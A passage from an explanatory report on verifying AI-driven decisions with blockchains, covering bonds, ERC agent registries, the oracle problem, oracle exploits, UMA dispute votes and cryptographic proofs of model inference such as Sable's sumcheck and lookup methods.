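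The clearest example is a penalty for signing two conflicting records. Ethereum takes part of a participant's deposit if they sign two different blocks for the same slot. The lender could similarly post a bond to back its promise to keep only one log. If anyone submits two different log hashes for the same day, both signed by the lender, the contract checks the signatures and takes the bond, without having to determine which log is accurate. The contract should not pay the whole bond to whoever reports the fault, because the lender could then get its money back by having a friend report it.

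A missing log entry is harder to prove, but a contract can set a deadline for producing it. Suppose an applicant has a signed receipt for her application and can't find her entry. She submits the receipt to the contract, and the lender has 48 hours to reply with the hash of her entry and the 20 hashes that connect it to an anchored root. If no valid reply arrives, the contract takes the bond. This would let an applicant enforce the log's completeness in her own case without relying on a court. It would not help someone who never got a receipt, and the contract would accept an entry full of false data.

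Some faults in a computation can also be proved. In *ERC-8004*, a forum thread about a proposed standard for AI agents, the developers of the AgentChain system describe how two parties who disagree about a result narrow their dispute to a single step. The developers say this takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The contract then checks that step and slashes whoever was wrong.

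None of these methods works for bad advice. If an agent recommends a loan that the borrower can't afford, there may be no conflicting signatures and no error in the computation, so somebody has to judge whether the recommendation was reasonable. In the same thread, AgentBond's developers describe a bond for such cases. Three reviewers compare the client's request with what the agent delivered, and if two agree that the agent failed, the contract pays the bond to the client. The contract automates only the payment, so the bond is only as reliable as the reviewers. At the time, AgentBond was running on a test network, where the money has no real value.

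AgentBond also calculates a reputation score from an agent's completed jobs and past slashing. Its developers say nobody can fake the score because every data point is an on-chain transaction. That seems too optimistic, since an agent's owner could hire the agent from a second account, pay it and get the money back, all through real transactions.

A smart contract can't take more than the operator deposited as a bond. A 10,000-euro bond won't deter a lender that stands to gain 100,000 euros from keeping a hidden second log.

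### Standards for agents and models

If every company designed its own registers of agents, models and checks, one company's contracts could not easily use another's registers. Ethereum's developers therefore publish proposals for common interfaces, called ERCs (Ethereum Requests for Comments). A proposal starts as a draft and becomes final when its text is stable, though companies often use drafts long before then. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 ERCs dealing directly with AI or agents were final.

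*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries through which agents from different organisations could find and assess each other. Ethereum's *ERC-7992* is for models whose operators prove the outputs cryptographically, and its *ERC-7007* is for tokens that represent AI-generated content, such as pictures.

| Standard | What goes on-chain | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
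| ERC-8004, identity | An agent's number, its owner and a link to a file describing its services | Whether the services exist and work |
| ERC-8004, reputation | Clients' scores, with optional tags | Whether a client ever used the agent, and how to weigh the scores |
| ERC-8004, validation | The chosen validator, a hash of the work and the validator's answer from 0 to 100 | The check itself, and any penalty for a false answer |
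| ERC-7992 | Hashes of the model, of the circuit used for proofs and of the key that checks them | Producing the proof, and the truth of the input |
| ERC-7007 | A token linked to a prompt, the content and a proof | Publishing a commitment to the model |

ERC-8004 is the most widely used of the three, although it is still a draft. Its identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026. The validation registry, which matters most for checking AI decisions, is not yet part of the official deployment. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, reported in September that the developers had withdrawn this registry to rework it with specialists in trusted hardware.

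By 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 networks. Most of the identities probably don't belong to working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 173,000 registrations made on three networks up to mid-May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The two counts don't show how fast the registry is growing, because the August figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May figures. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public interface, while Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations from the chains themselves.

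The reputation scores are also weak evidence. Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and operators, and they can easily open another account. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain named neither a payment nor a task. The registry accepts scores with practically no upper or lower limit, and its summary function returns a plain average. So if an agent has n ratings averaging m, a single new rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to any target τ. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0. Even if scores were capped at 100, one top rating would lift the typical agent above 90. Submitting a rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

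Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. On this test, 59% to 91% of reviewers looked coordinated, depending on the chain. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated customers of one exchange can have it too. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that unfiltered scores are open to manipulation and expects other services to decide which reviewers to trust. Singh recommends counting only reviews from known clients or with proof of payment, which would currently leave very few reviews. He adds that an owner can sell an agent's identity along with its reputation, and that a model update can suddenly change the agent's behaviour. A developer in the forum thread on *ERC-8004* describes another limit as "Identity ≠ authorization",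 meaning that a registry can help establish who an agent is, but the owner of the money still needs separate rules for what the agent may spend.

*ERC-7992* would be more useful to the lender. A contract submits a model's number, a commitment to the input, the output and a proof, and the transaction fails unless the proof matches the registered model. Aryaethn (2025) published the standard as a draft, and its sample code contains only a placeholder that accepts every proof. A model's owner can replace the registered hashes under the same number, so the standard advises contracts to store the hashes they expect. This would prevent the lender from switching models unnoticed.

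ERC-7007 accepts either a cryptographic proof or a result that nobody has successfully challenged within a set time. However, *ERC-8274*, a later proposal for a common way to check such proofs, points out that its interface has no field for identifying the model. Unless the issuer adds that check, a proof could be valid for a cheaper model than the one a buyer expects.

With a working version of ERC-7992, the lender's contract could pay only when a proof shows that the committed model gave a score of 650 or more on the committed input. If that input included the application number, the contract would no longer accept the swapped numbers. But it would still have to rely on the lender's computers for the applicant's income and debts.

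## The oracle problem: why a contract cannot check facts outside the chain

The lender's contract has to rely on a report of the applicant's income because it can't look the figure up. Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, described this limit in 2011, when he wrote that Bitcoin nodes "cannot measure arbitrary conditions" and must rely on an "oracle". *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) traces this history and cites a 2014 post titled "The Oracle Problem" by a user called Dalovindj. In interviews, early Bitcoin developers described bringing in outside data as "cheating".

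### From identical results to trusted reporters

The argument has four steps:

1. Every node must get the same result when it runs a contract, including a node that joins in five years and replays the old blocks. A contract can therefore read only data that is already on the chain.
2. A fact from outside reaches the chain only if somebody sends a message that states it.
3. The nodes can check the message's format and signature, and they can agree on when it arrived. They have nothing to compare its content with.
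4. A contract that acts on outside facts is therefore only as reliable as the people and machines that report them.

Suppose an applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, and a signed message on the chain gives that figure. Now suppose she earns 1,800, and somebody sends the same message by mistake or to defraud the lender. Everything on the chain is the same in both cases, so the contract produces the same result and pays in both or in neither. Better code can't change this, because a contract can read only what is on the chain.

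If every node looked up the income itself and then voted on the answer, the nodes would become the reporters. A node that replayed the block years later would have to accept the recorded vote, since the source might have changed.

The argument does not apply to facts already on the chain. If a borrower repays a loan in digital dollars, the contract can find the payment in the chain's own records. If employers paid salaries on-chain, the contract could also add up what an applicant receives each month, but it couldn't check whether the paying account belonged to her employer or to her brother.

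The oracle problem also doesn't apply when a signature makes the statement true. Caldarelli mentions certificates that MIT signs and records on Bitcoin. The university itself decides who gets a degree, so there is little to check beyond whether its signature is genuine. The same goes for the lender's approval of a loan. Income is different, because what an employer pays doesn't depend on what anyone signs.

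Most oracle designs deliver facts as messages and are meant to make false messages rarer or more expensive. Many are meant only to ensure that messages are authentic, which Allen and colleagues distinguish from being true.

### Asking several reporters

The usual way to avoid depending on one reporter is to use a committee of nodes that fetch the data independently. A program then combines their answers, often by taking the median. Suppose five honest nodes report the price of ether as 1,998, 1,999, 2,000, 2,001 and 2,002 dollars, and two dishonest ones report 9,000. The average of all seven is 4,000, but the median is 2,001, which is within the range of the honest reports.

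Allen and colleagues give an example in which less than one third of the nodes can be dishonest. The limit exists because dishonest nodes may not answer. If f of n nodes are dishonest, the program can therefore wait for only n − f reports. But the dishonest nodes may also answer quickly while some honest nodes are slow, so those n − f reports may include f dishonest ones. To guarantee an honest majority, n − f must be greater than 2f, so n must be greater than 3f. With ten nodes and three dishonest ones, the program uses seven reports, at least four of them honest. With four dishonest nodes, it uses six reports, and only two may be honest.

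This calculation assumes that the nodes belong to different people. Caldarelli describes Orisi, an early committee system for Bitcoin whose reporters were anonymous. One person could have run several of them, and separate reporters could have colluded.

A committee also needs several sources. The price of ether is available from many exchanges, but the applicant's debts may be on file at only one credit bureau. If the bureau missed a repayment, ten honest nodes will all report the same wrong figure.

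The bureau could instead sign its data and send it directly to the chain, which is called a first-party oracle. This removes the nodes in between, and a well-known institution has a reputation to lose. However, nobody can oblige a bureau to offer the service, and its signature would not correct the missed repayment.

### Proving what a website sent

An applicant can usually see her own credit report by logging in to a website. She could send the lender a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to forge. The secure connection doesn't help much either. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, authenticates messages with a secret key that the browser and the server share. Since the applicant's own computer has that key, she could have made a message herself, and an outsider couldn't tell it from one the server sent.

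Websites could switch to a version of TLS that signs the data they send, but every site would have to upgrade. Allen and colleagues describe three designs that work with existing websites and prevent the applicant from using the TLS session key to forge a page.

Town Crier puts the browser's side of the connection inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement, called an attestation, of what code it runs. The applicant sends a program in the TEE her encrypted password and a question, such as whether her credit score is above 700. The program logs in, fetches the page, and returns the answer with the attestation. The lender learns nothing else about her. This design requires trust in the processor's manufacturer and in whoever has physical access to the machine.

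DECO avoids special hardware by splitting the key between the applicant and the oracle, so that neither has all of it. They set up the connection together using two-party computation, which lets each contribute a secret without showing it to the other. With the oracle's help, the applicant requests the page and commits to the encrypted reply. She then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the page contains a score above 700 without revealing anything else.

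DECO also has a faster mode in which the applicant connects to the website through the oracle. The oracle passes on the encrypted traffic without being able to read it and keeps a copy of what the server sent. The applicant then proves her statement about that copy. An attacker who diverts the oracle's internet traffic could impersonate the website, so Allen and colleagues recommend the split key when much is at stake.

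The industry calls all of these designs "zkTLS", although the ones that use a TEE need no zero-knowledge proof. Several are in commercial use. Chainlink, a company that runs oracle networks, offers Town Crier and DECO as part of a larger product.

For the lender, such a design could establish claim 4, that the input came from the stated source. When the employee copied the debt figure from the application form, the contract could have rejected the application because there would have been no proof of a session with the bureau. But in DECO the contract takes no part in the session, so it relies on the oracle's statement that the split-key procedure took place. If the applicant and the oracle worked together, they would have the whole key and could forge any page. The lender therefore can't expect to convince outsiders if it plays both roles.

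### Genuine signatures on wrong values

Some facts originate from an instrument. A sensor can contain a chip that signs each reading with its own key, so no person is needed between the measurement and the chain. This assumes that the key stays in the chip and that the sensor measures what the contract is about.

In April 2026, somebody apparently interfered with the thermometer at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket, a betting platform, used its readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evening of 15 April, the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after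 Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second.

The French weather service filed a complaint with the police. Some weather enthusiasts suspected that someone had heated the thermometer with a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when Kennedy and colleagues wrote. If the enthusiasts were right, a signing chip would have made no difference, because the thermometer would have correctly measured the warm air around it and the signature would have been genuine. People noticed the problem because the readings didn't fit the rest of the weather data. Polymarket then moved its Paris bets to the airport at Le Bourget, where the same trick could presumably work.

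An attacker can also steal an oracle's signing key. In mid-July 2026, Ostium, a trading platform that gets its prices from outside the chain, lost $23.75 million, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). The attacker broke into the computers that supplied the prices, submitted false prices that the contract accepted as valid, and rapidly opened and closed large positions at a profit. The loss was more than a third of the roughly $63 million the platform had held. Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* reports that the attacker is suspected of stealing the oracle's private key. If so, any node that checked the signature on a false price would have found it valid.

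Even an accurate price can cause losses if a contract applies it to the wrong asset. In February 2026, the lending service Ploutos used a feed of bitcoin's price to value USDC, a token worth one dollar. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* reported that an attacker put up eight USDC as collateral and borrowed 187 ether, which cost the service almost $400,000. The Moonwell loss in the same month came from a similar mistake in a code change that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write. The change valued a token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

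Traders can also move a market price. Caldarelli gives the example of the 2022 attack on Mango Markets, in which traders pushed up the price an oracle reported and borrowed against the inflated collateral. An attacker may not need much capital, since some services offer flash loans, which require no collateral because the borrower has to repay them within the same transaction.

A common defence is a time-weighted average. If a token trades at $1 for 29 minutes and somebody pushes it to $10 for one minute, the half-hour average is (29 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 30 = $1.30. A price spike that reverses within a single transaction has no duration, so it doesn't affect the average. But the average also reacts slowly to real changes. If the token falls to 50 cents, the average is still 75 cents after fifteen minutes, and borrowers can use that delay.

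Attackers may now find other methods more profitable. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* that errors in the contracts' logic now account for 55% of flash-loan losses, so a contract with a perfect price feed can still lose its money. Key theft is a larger problem. Protos counted more than $900 million in losses from on-chain financial services in the first half of 2026, and over 80% of that came from stolen keys and attacks on the bridges that move assets between blockchains.

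### Bonds, challenges and votes

Many questions, such as whether two governments have signed an agreement, have no sensor or price feed to answer them. Polymarket settles many of these through UMA, an optimistic oracle that accepts an answer unless someone challenges it in time. UMA's designers concede that the nodes can't judge the answer, so they try to make lying unprofitable.

Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a bond. Others have between two hours and two days to dispute it. If nobody does, the answer stands. On Polymarket, a first dispute restarts the question with a new proposal, and another dispute can send it to a vote among the holders of UMA's token. Voters commit to their votes before revealing them, so they can't copy each other. The vote takes two to four days, and those who vote wrongly lose some of their tokens.

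People rarely dispute the answers proposed on Polymarket. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. This may mean that almost all proposals are right, but a false answer that nobody checked would also appear as undisputed. Nechepurenko calls an answer final when nobody can change it any more through the ordinary challenge process, and adds that this is "not a claim about metaphysical truth".

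The bond alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a proposer would gain 100,000 dollars from a false answer and lose a bond of 750 if somebody disputes it. If u is the probability that nobody does, lying pays on average when

u × 100,000 > (1 − u) × 750

which is true for any u above about 0.74%. Honest answers therefore depend on a near certainty that someone is watching. On Polymarket, the people who bet on the other side have every reason to watch.

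If a question goes to a vote, an attacker needs enough tokens to control the result. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), UMA's designers aim to ensure that an attacker would lose more money by buying a large enough majority than they could gain from a false result. The loss is less than the price of the tokens, because the attacker can sell them afterwards, though probably at a lower price. The gain is hard to estimate, since one vote can affect contracts that UMA doesn't know about. Nechepurenko also warns that the total amount bet is not the same as what one person can win.

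A March 2025 vote on a Polymarket bet shows how token voting can go wrong. CoinDesk (2025) reported on the $7 million bet, which was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. The required bond was $750. Between 24 and 25 March, the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, although the governments had announced no agreement. Polymarket settled the bet as "yes" on 25 March.

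Accounts differ on who was responsible. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats a report that a single holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about 25% of the votes. According to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, one large voter had about 1.3 million tokens, and nobody seems to have made much money from the result. Neither amount is a majority, so other holders must have voted "yes" too. They may have misread the rules or followed the largest voter. UMA has no independent record of the truth, so it treats a vote as wrong if it differs from the result. A voter who expects the majority to be mistaken can therefore expect to lose money by voting honestly.

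Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. UMA has since added a version that lets whoever asks a question restrict who may propose answers. This should reduce careless proposals, but it also means relying on selected reporters.

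Other disputes concern the meaning of a question. Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the voters eventually decided that this was not a suit. Everyone could see what he wore, so better data would not have settled the dispute. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes another case, in which two players were both declared winners at the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but the contract allowed only one winning answer.

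Market creators can clarify the rules while a question is open, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications. These clarifications can help, but they also give the creator some influence over the result.

The lender would find an optimistic oracle hard to use. If the lender claimed that an applicant earns 1,800 euros, hardly anyone except her and her employer would know whether to dispute the claim. She might not have $750 for a bond, and the token holders could judge the dispute only if she showed them her payslips.

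### Whether AI can check the facts

AI could take over some of the reporters' work, since a language model can read a news article or a payslip and compare it with other documents. Caldarelli asks whether this solves the oracle problem and concludes that "the answer is clearly no, but it can help mitigate it". A model can flag a price that looks odd, but it can't confirm the price without more outside data, and if that data is wrong, its conclusion will be wrong too. The model is also one more component that users have to trust and attackers can try to deceive, because it doesn't replace any part of the existing oracle. Consulting several models may not help if their training data was similar and they make the same mistakes.

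Caldarelli also collects evidence that AI can help. In one prototype, an oracle that learned which sources to trust detected 92% of fraudulent data, compared with 78% for a conventional one, and it wrongly rejected good data less often. Researchers at Chainlink built a system around GPT-4 to settle Polymarket questions, and it got up to 89% of 1,660 test cases right. It did best when official data was available, as with sports results.

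The best reply to Caldarelli is that his standard is too strict. Judges, journalists and loan officers also have no direct access to past events. They compare documents and testimony, and people rely on their conclusions because those conclusions are usually right and hard to manipulate. An oracle could be good enough in the same sense, and AI might make it much better by checking far more sources than a person has time for. If three independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

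Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) provide some support for this reply in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*. They gave five language models with web access 259 disputed Polymarket questions and told them to use only information from before UMA's final decision. The best model agreed with UMA in 232 cases, or 89.58%. Newer models might do better. But Wen and colleagues measured agreement with the vote, so a model that said "yes" in a case like the minerals bet would have counted as correct. The models were also poor at predicting from the rules alone which questions would be disputed. The best one was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

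*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* suggests a sensible compromise in which language models handle questions too varied for a simple data feed and people decide the ambiguous ones.

The calculation with three sources is too optimistic for the lender, because an applicant's payslip, bank statement and tax record all depend on what her employer paid and declared. A sham employer could produce a consistent set. A fraudster with access to the same model could also test forgeries privately until one passed.

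As the reply argues, a lender doesn't need certainty about income, and a better oracle is worth having. But Caldarelli is right that the contract still can't distinguish a true report from a convincing false one, though AI can change how often that matters.

### Income and scores

In the lender's system, outside data enters at two points. The model receives the applicant's income and debts, and the contract receives the model's score. Both come from the lender's computers, and the contract cannot check either one without further evidence. The lender can provide that evidence for the score but not for the income.

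A score is the result of a calculation, y = f(θ, x), where θ is the model's parameters and x is the applicant's data. Once θ and x are fixed, there is only one correct y. The committed model would give the same score for the figures in x whether the applicant actually earns 2,400 euros or 1,800. In principle, the nodes could therefore check the score by repeating the calculation.

For a large model this would cost too much, but cryptographers can produce a short proof that a calculation was done correctly. Every node that checks the proof gets the same answer, as the blockchain requires. The lender can produce the proof itself, because making a valid proof for a wrong score would be practically impossible. The lender's honesty is then no longer needed to establish claim 3, that the committed model gave this output on this input.

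This works only if the calculation is fully specified. Caldarelli points out that language models often give different answers to the same question, partly because they choose words at random. The lender would have to fix the random numbers and the rounding method along with the parameters.

The applicant's income depends on what her employer pays her, which can't be derived from the parameters, the application form or anything else on the chain. A proof can show that a payslip carries a certain signature, or that a bank's website displayed a certain number, because checking these is also a calculation on data. But it can't rule out that the payslip or the website was wrong.

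Suppose the lender adopts both tools, and its contract accepts a score only with proof that the debt figure came from the credit bureau and proof that the committed model calculated the score from it. If the bureau has overstated an applicant's debts, she still gets 580, and both proofs are valid. Her only remedy is to persuade the bureau to correct its records. If it does, the lender can run the model again and produce two new proofs. Those proofs would be just as valid if the correction were wrong.

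## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given output

A proof of inference cryptographically proves claim 3, that the committed model gave this output on this input. Developers usually call the field zkML, for zero-knowledge machine learning, although some of its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Allen and colleagues point out that people in crypto often say "ZK" when they mean only that a proof is short.

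### The statement and its three properties

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves the outputs of language models with about 32 billion parameters. The statement it proves has this form:

y = F(W, x, r)

W stands for the model's weights (its parameters), x for the input and y for the output. The seed r is a number from which the software derives all its random choices. F is the complete procedure, including every rounding step and the rule for when to stop. Whoever checks the proof (the verifier) knows x, r and y but has only a commitment to W. The proof shows that running F on x and r with weights matching this commitment gives y. In the lender's case, x is the applicant's data and y is 580. A credit model makes no random choices, so the lender could leave out r.

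The statement needs to include the seed and the stopping rule because a dishonest operator could otherwise exploit either one. If the operator chose the seed, it could try many seeds and prove the answer it liked best. Sable therefore computes the seed by hashing the prompt, the commitment, the settings and a random number from the client. Without the stopping rule, the operator could cut an answer short and still prove it, because the model did generate the part that remains.

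A useful proof system must be sound, meaning that nobody can in practice produce a valid proof of a false statement. A small chance of success always remains, which Solberg puts at no more than 2^−103.4 per attempt, where an attempt is one evaluation of a hash function. An attacker who made 2^60 attempts, about a billion billion, would have roughly a one in 12 trillion chance of succeeding.

The proof should also be succinct, meaning that it is short and takes much less time to check than the computation would take to repeat. A system can do well on proof length and badly on checking time, or the reverse.

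A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a few encoded weights at random positions. Someone who collected about 19,000 of them could work out the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public. A lender that wants to keep its model secret, or its applicants' data off a public chain, needs a zero-knowledge proof.

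### From decimals to equations

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in an order that varies with the chip and with how many requests it is handling. If a rounding difference changes one word of an answer, all the later words may change too.

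A proof needs a function with exactly one correct result, so developers first convert the model to integers and specify every rounding step. A weight of 0.73 could become 93, in units of 1/128. In Sable, each weight is an integer from −127 to 127, and lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential. The proof covers only this integer version, which sometimes gives different answers from the original model, so the lender would have to use the integer version for its decisions.

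The next step is to express the integer calculation as equations over a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and results wrap around at p, like hours on a clock. Sable uses p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or 2,130,706,433, because numbers this size fit into the 32-bit units that GPUs handle quickly.

If p were 101, then 60 + 50 would wrap around to 9, and a dishonest prover could pass off 9 as the true sum. The system therefore has to keep every intermediate result too small to wrap. In Sable's linear layers, for example, each sum has at most 2^15 products of two small integers and stays below 2^29.

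Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations, but rounding needs extra values from the prover. To show that 12,000 / 128 rounds down to 93, the prover supplies the remainder, 96, and the verifier's equation is

12,000 = 128 × 93 + 96

The numbers 92 and 224 would also satisfy this equation, so the proof has to show that the remainder lies between 0 and 127. A lookup table can be used to check this.

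The prover collects all the intermediate values of the run and commits to them before any checking starts. For 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to about 117 billion numbers, of which 34 billion are weights. Most of the computation for a proof goes into encoding and hashing these numbers and proving the relations between them.

A language model writes one token at a time, but the prover can process the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass. Because each token depends only on the ones before it, this pass gives the model's choice at every position. The proof then shows that these choices match the answer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished output, which avoids modeling the generation process inside the proof.

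### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without recomputing it. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C for these matrices:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |
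```

The verifier picks a random vector v, for example (2, 3), and checks whether A(Bv) = Cv.

- Bv = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)
- A(Bv) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)
- Cv = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236)

The two results match. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner, the last line would give (104, 239), and the verifier would reject the claim.

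A wrong matrix can pass by luck. If the prover adds 3 to the bottom left entry and subtracts 2 from the bottom right, the errors cancel for v = (2, 3), because 3×2 − 2×3 = 0. To plan this, the prover would need to know v in advance, so it has to commit to C before the verifier picks any random numbers. If C is wrong, at least one row of errors (d₁, d₂) isn't zero, and C passes only if d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ = 0 for that row. At most one in p vectors satisfies this equation, so with Sable's p the chance would be less than one in two billion.

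For 2×2 matrices, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product itself. But for n×n matrices, the ordinary method of computing the product takes n³ multiplications and the check takes 3n². With n = 5,120, the width of the main model that Solberg tested, the product takes 134 billion multiplications and the check takes 79 million, about 1,700 times fewer.

Freivalds' verifier still has to read all three matrices, but the lender wants to keep its weights secret. Modern systems therefore use sumcheck, a related method that reduces a claim about a whole matrix to claims about single numbers.

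The first step defines rows and columns between and beyond the real ones. With the real rows numbered 0 and 1, row s is (1 − s) × row 0 + s × row 1 for any number s, and columns work the same way. Suppose the verifier picks row 3 and column 2 at random. Row 3 of A is −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8), and column 2 of B is (7, 9). If C is correct, its entry at row 3, column 2 must be 7×7 + 8×9 = 121, and computing that entry from C does give 121.

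To prove this sum, the prover replaces the position in the row by a variable k. The row (7, 8) becomes 7 + k and the column (7, 9) becomes 7 + 2k, so that k = 0 gives the first entry and k = 1 the second. The product is

g(k) = (7 + k)(7 + 2k) = 49 + 21k + 2k²

The prover sends g. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121, then picks a random value, say k = 4, and computes g(4) = 165. The verifier then only has to check that A's row has the value 11 at k = 4 and B's column has the value 15, since 11 × 15 = 165.

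If C had been wrong and the verifier had expected 122, the prover would have had to send a different polynomial whose values added up to 122. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random k would almost certainly reveal the difference.

With larger matrices, the position takes several binary digits, and the procedure takes one round per digit. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial q in one variable, and the verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) equals the current claim. The value of q at a random point then becomes the next claim. For a row of 5,120 entries, 13 rounds are enough, because 13 binary digits can label 2^13 = 8,192 positions. To further reduce the chance of a lucky guess, Sable draws the random numbers from a larger field with about 2^124 elements.

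The verifier must still check one claimed value for A and one for B. In a language model, A usually contains the results of earlier steps, so the verifier can check its value with another sumcheck on those steps, working backwards from the model's output to its prompt. B contains the weights, so the prover shows that B's claimed value is consistent with the commitment to them.

Checking a plain hash of the weights would require the whole file, so Sable first encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, which turns any two different sets of weights into codewords that differ in more than half their positions. It stores the codewords in Merkle trees like the one for the lender's log and opens 153 random positions. A prover who used different weights would almost certainly fail at one of them.

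### Lookup tables and Fiat–Shamir

Sumcheck works well for sums and products, but models also use functions such as the exponential, which has no simple equation over a finite field. For these, the system publishes a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The prover uses the same method to show that a remainder lies between 0 and 127.

Checking each lookup separately would take too long, so Sable checks them in large groups with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 3. The prover states how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks the following equation at a random value of Z:

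1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3)

If the prover had used a 5, the left side would contain the term 1/(Z − 5), which the right side lacks, so the two sides would differ for almost every Z. For pairs of inputs and outputs, the prover first uses random coefficients to combine each pair into one number.

Solberg had to deal with a gap in this method that let a prover hide a wrong value by using it p times. For example, p copies of 1/(Z − 5) add up to p/(Z − 5), which is zero because p equals zero in the finite field. A proof for 4,096 tokens requires about 108 billion lookups, around 50 times p, so Sable divides them into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

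In the process described so far, the verifier chooses random numbers and sends them to the prover. That would be awkward for a contract, and someone reading the exchange later couldn't tell whether the numbers had been random. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces each random number with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can't predict the hash before fixing its messages, and anyone can recompute it later. One Sable proof uses about 506,000 such numbers.

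With Fiat–Shamir, a dishonest prover can privately change a message and try again until it gets a favourable hash, so Solberg states the chance of success per attempt. Sable also makes each attempt at the most critical steps require a lot of computation. For example, before the system chooses the 153 positions, the prover must solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hash computations.

### What a proof costs

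Early proofs covered small models or took a long time. The table shows developments since 2024. The figures for zkLLM and for FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, come from Solberg's comparison.

| System | Model | Measured proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens on one A100 GPU | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Under 25 s | Yes |
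| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | Yes |
| NanoZK (2026) | One transformer block of width 128 | 94.2 s on a CPU | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 223 s for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens on one H100 GPU | Yes |

The older figures are hard to compare with the newer ones. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *zkGPT* that they proved GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, up to 279 times faster than earlier systems. But Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran it on 64 tokens, using a machine with 192 processor cores, the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the 0.095 seconds the model took to respond.

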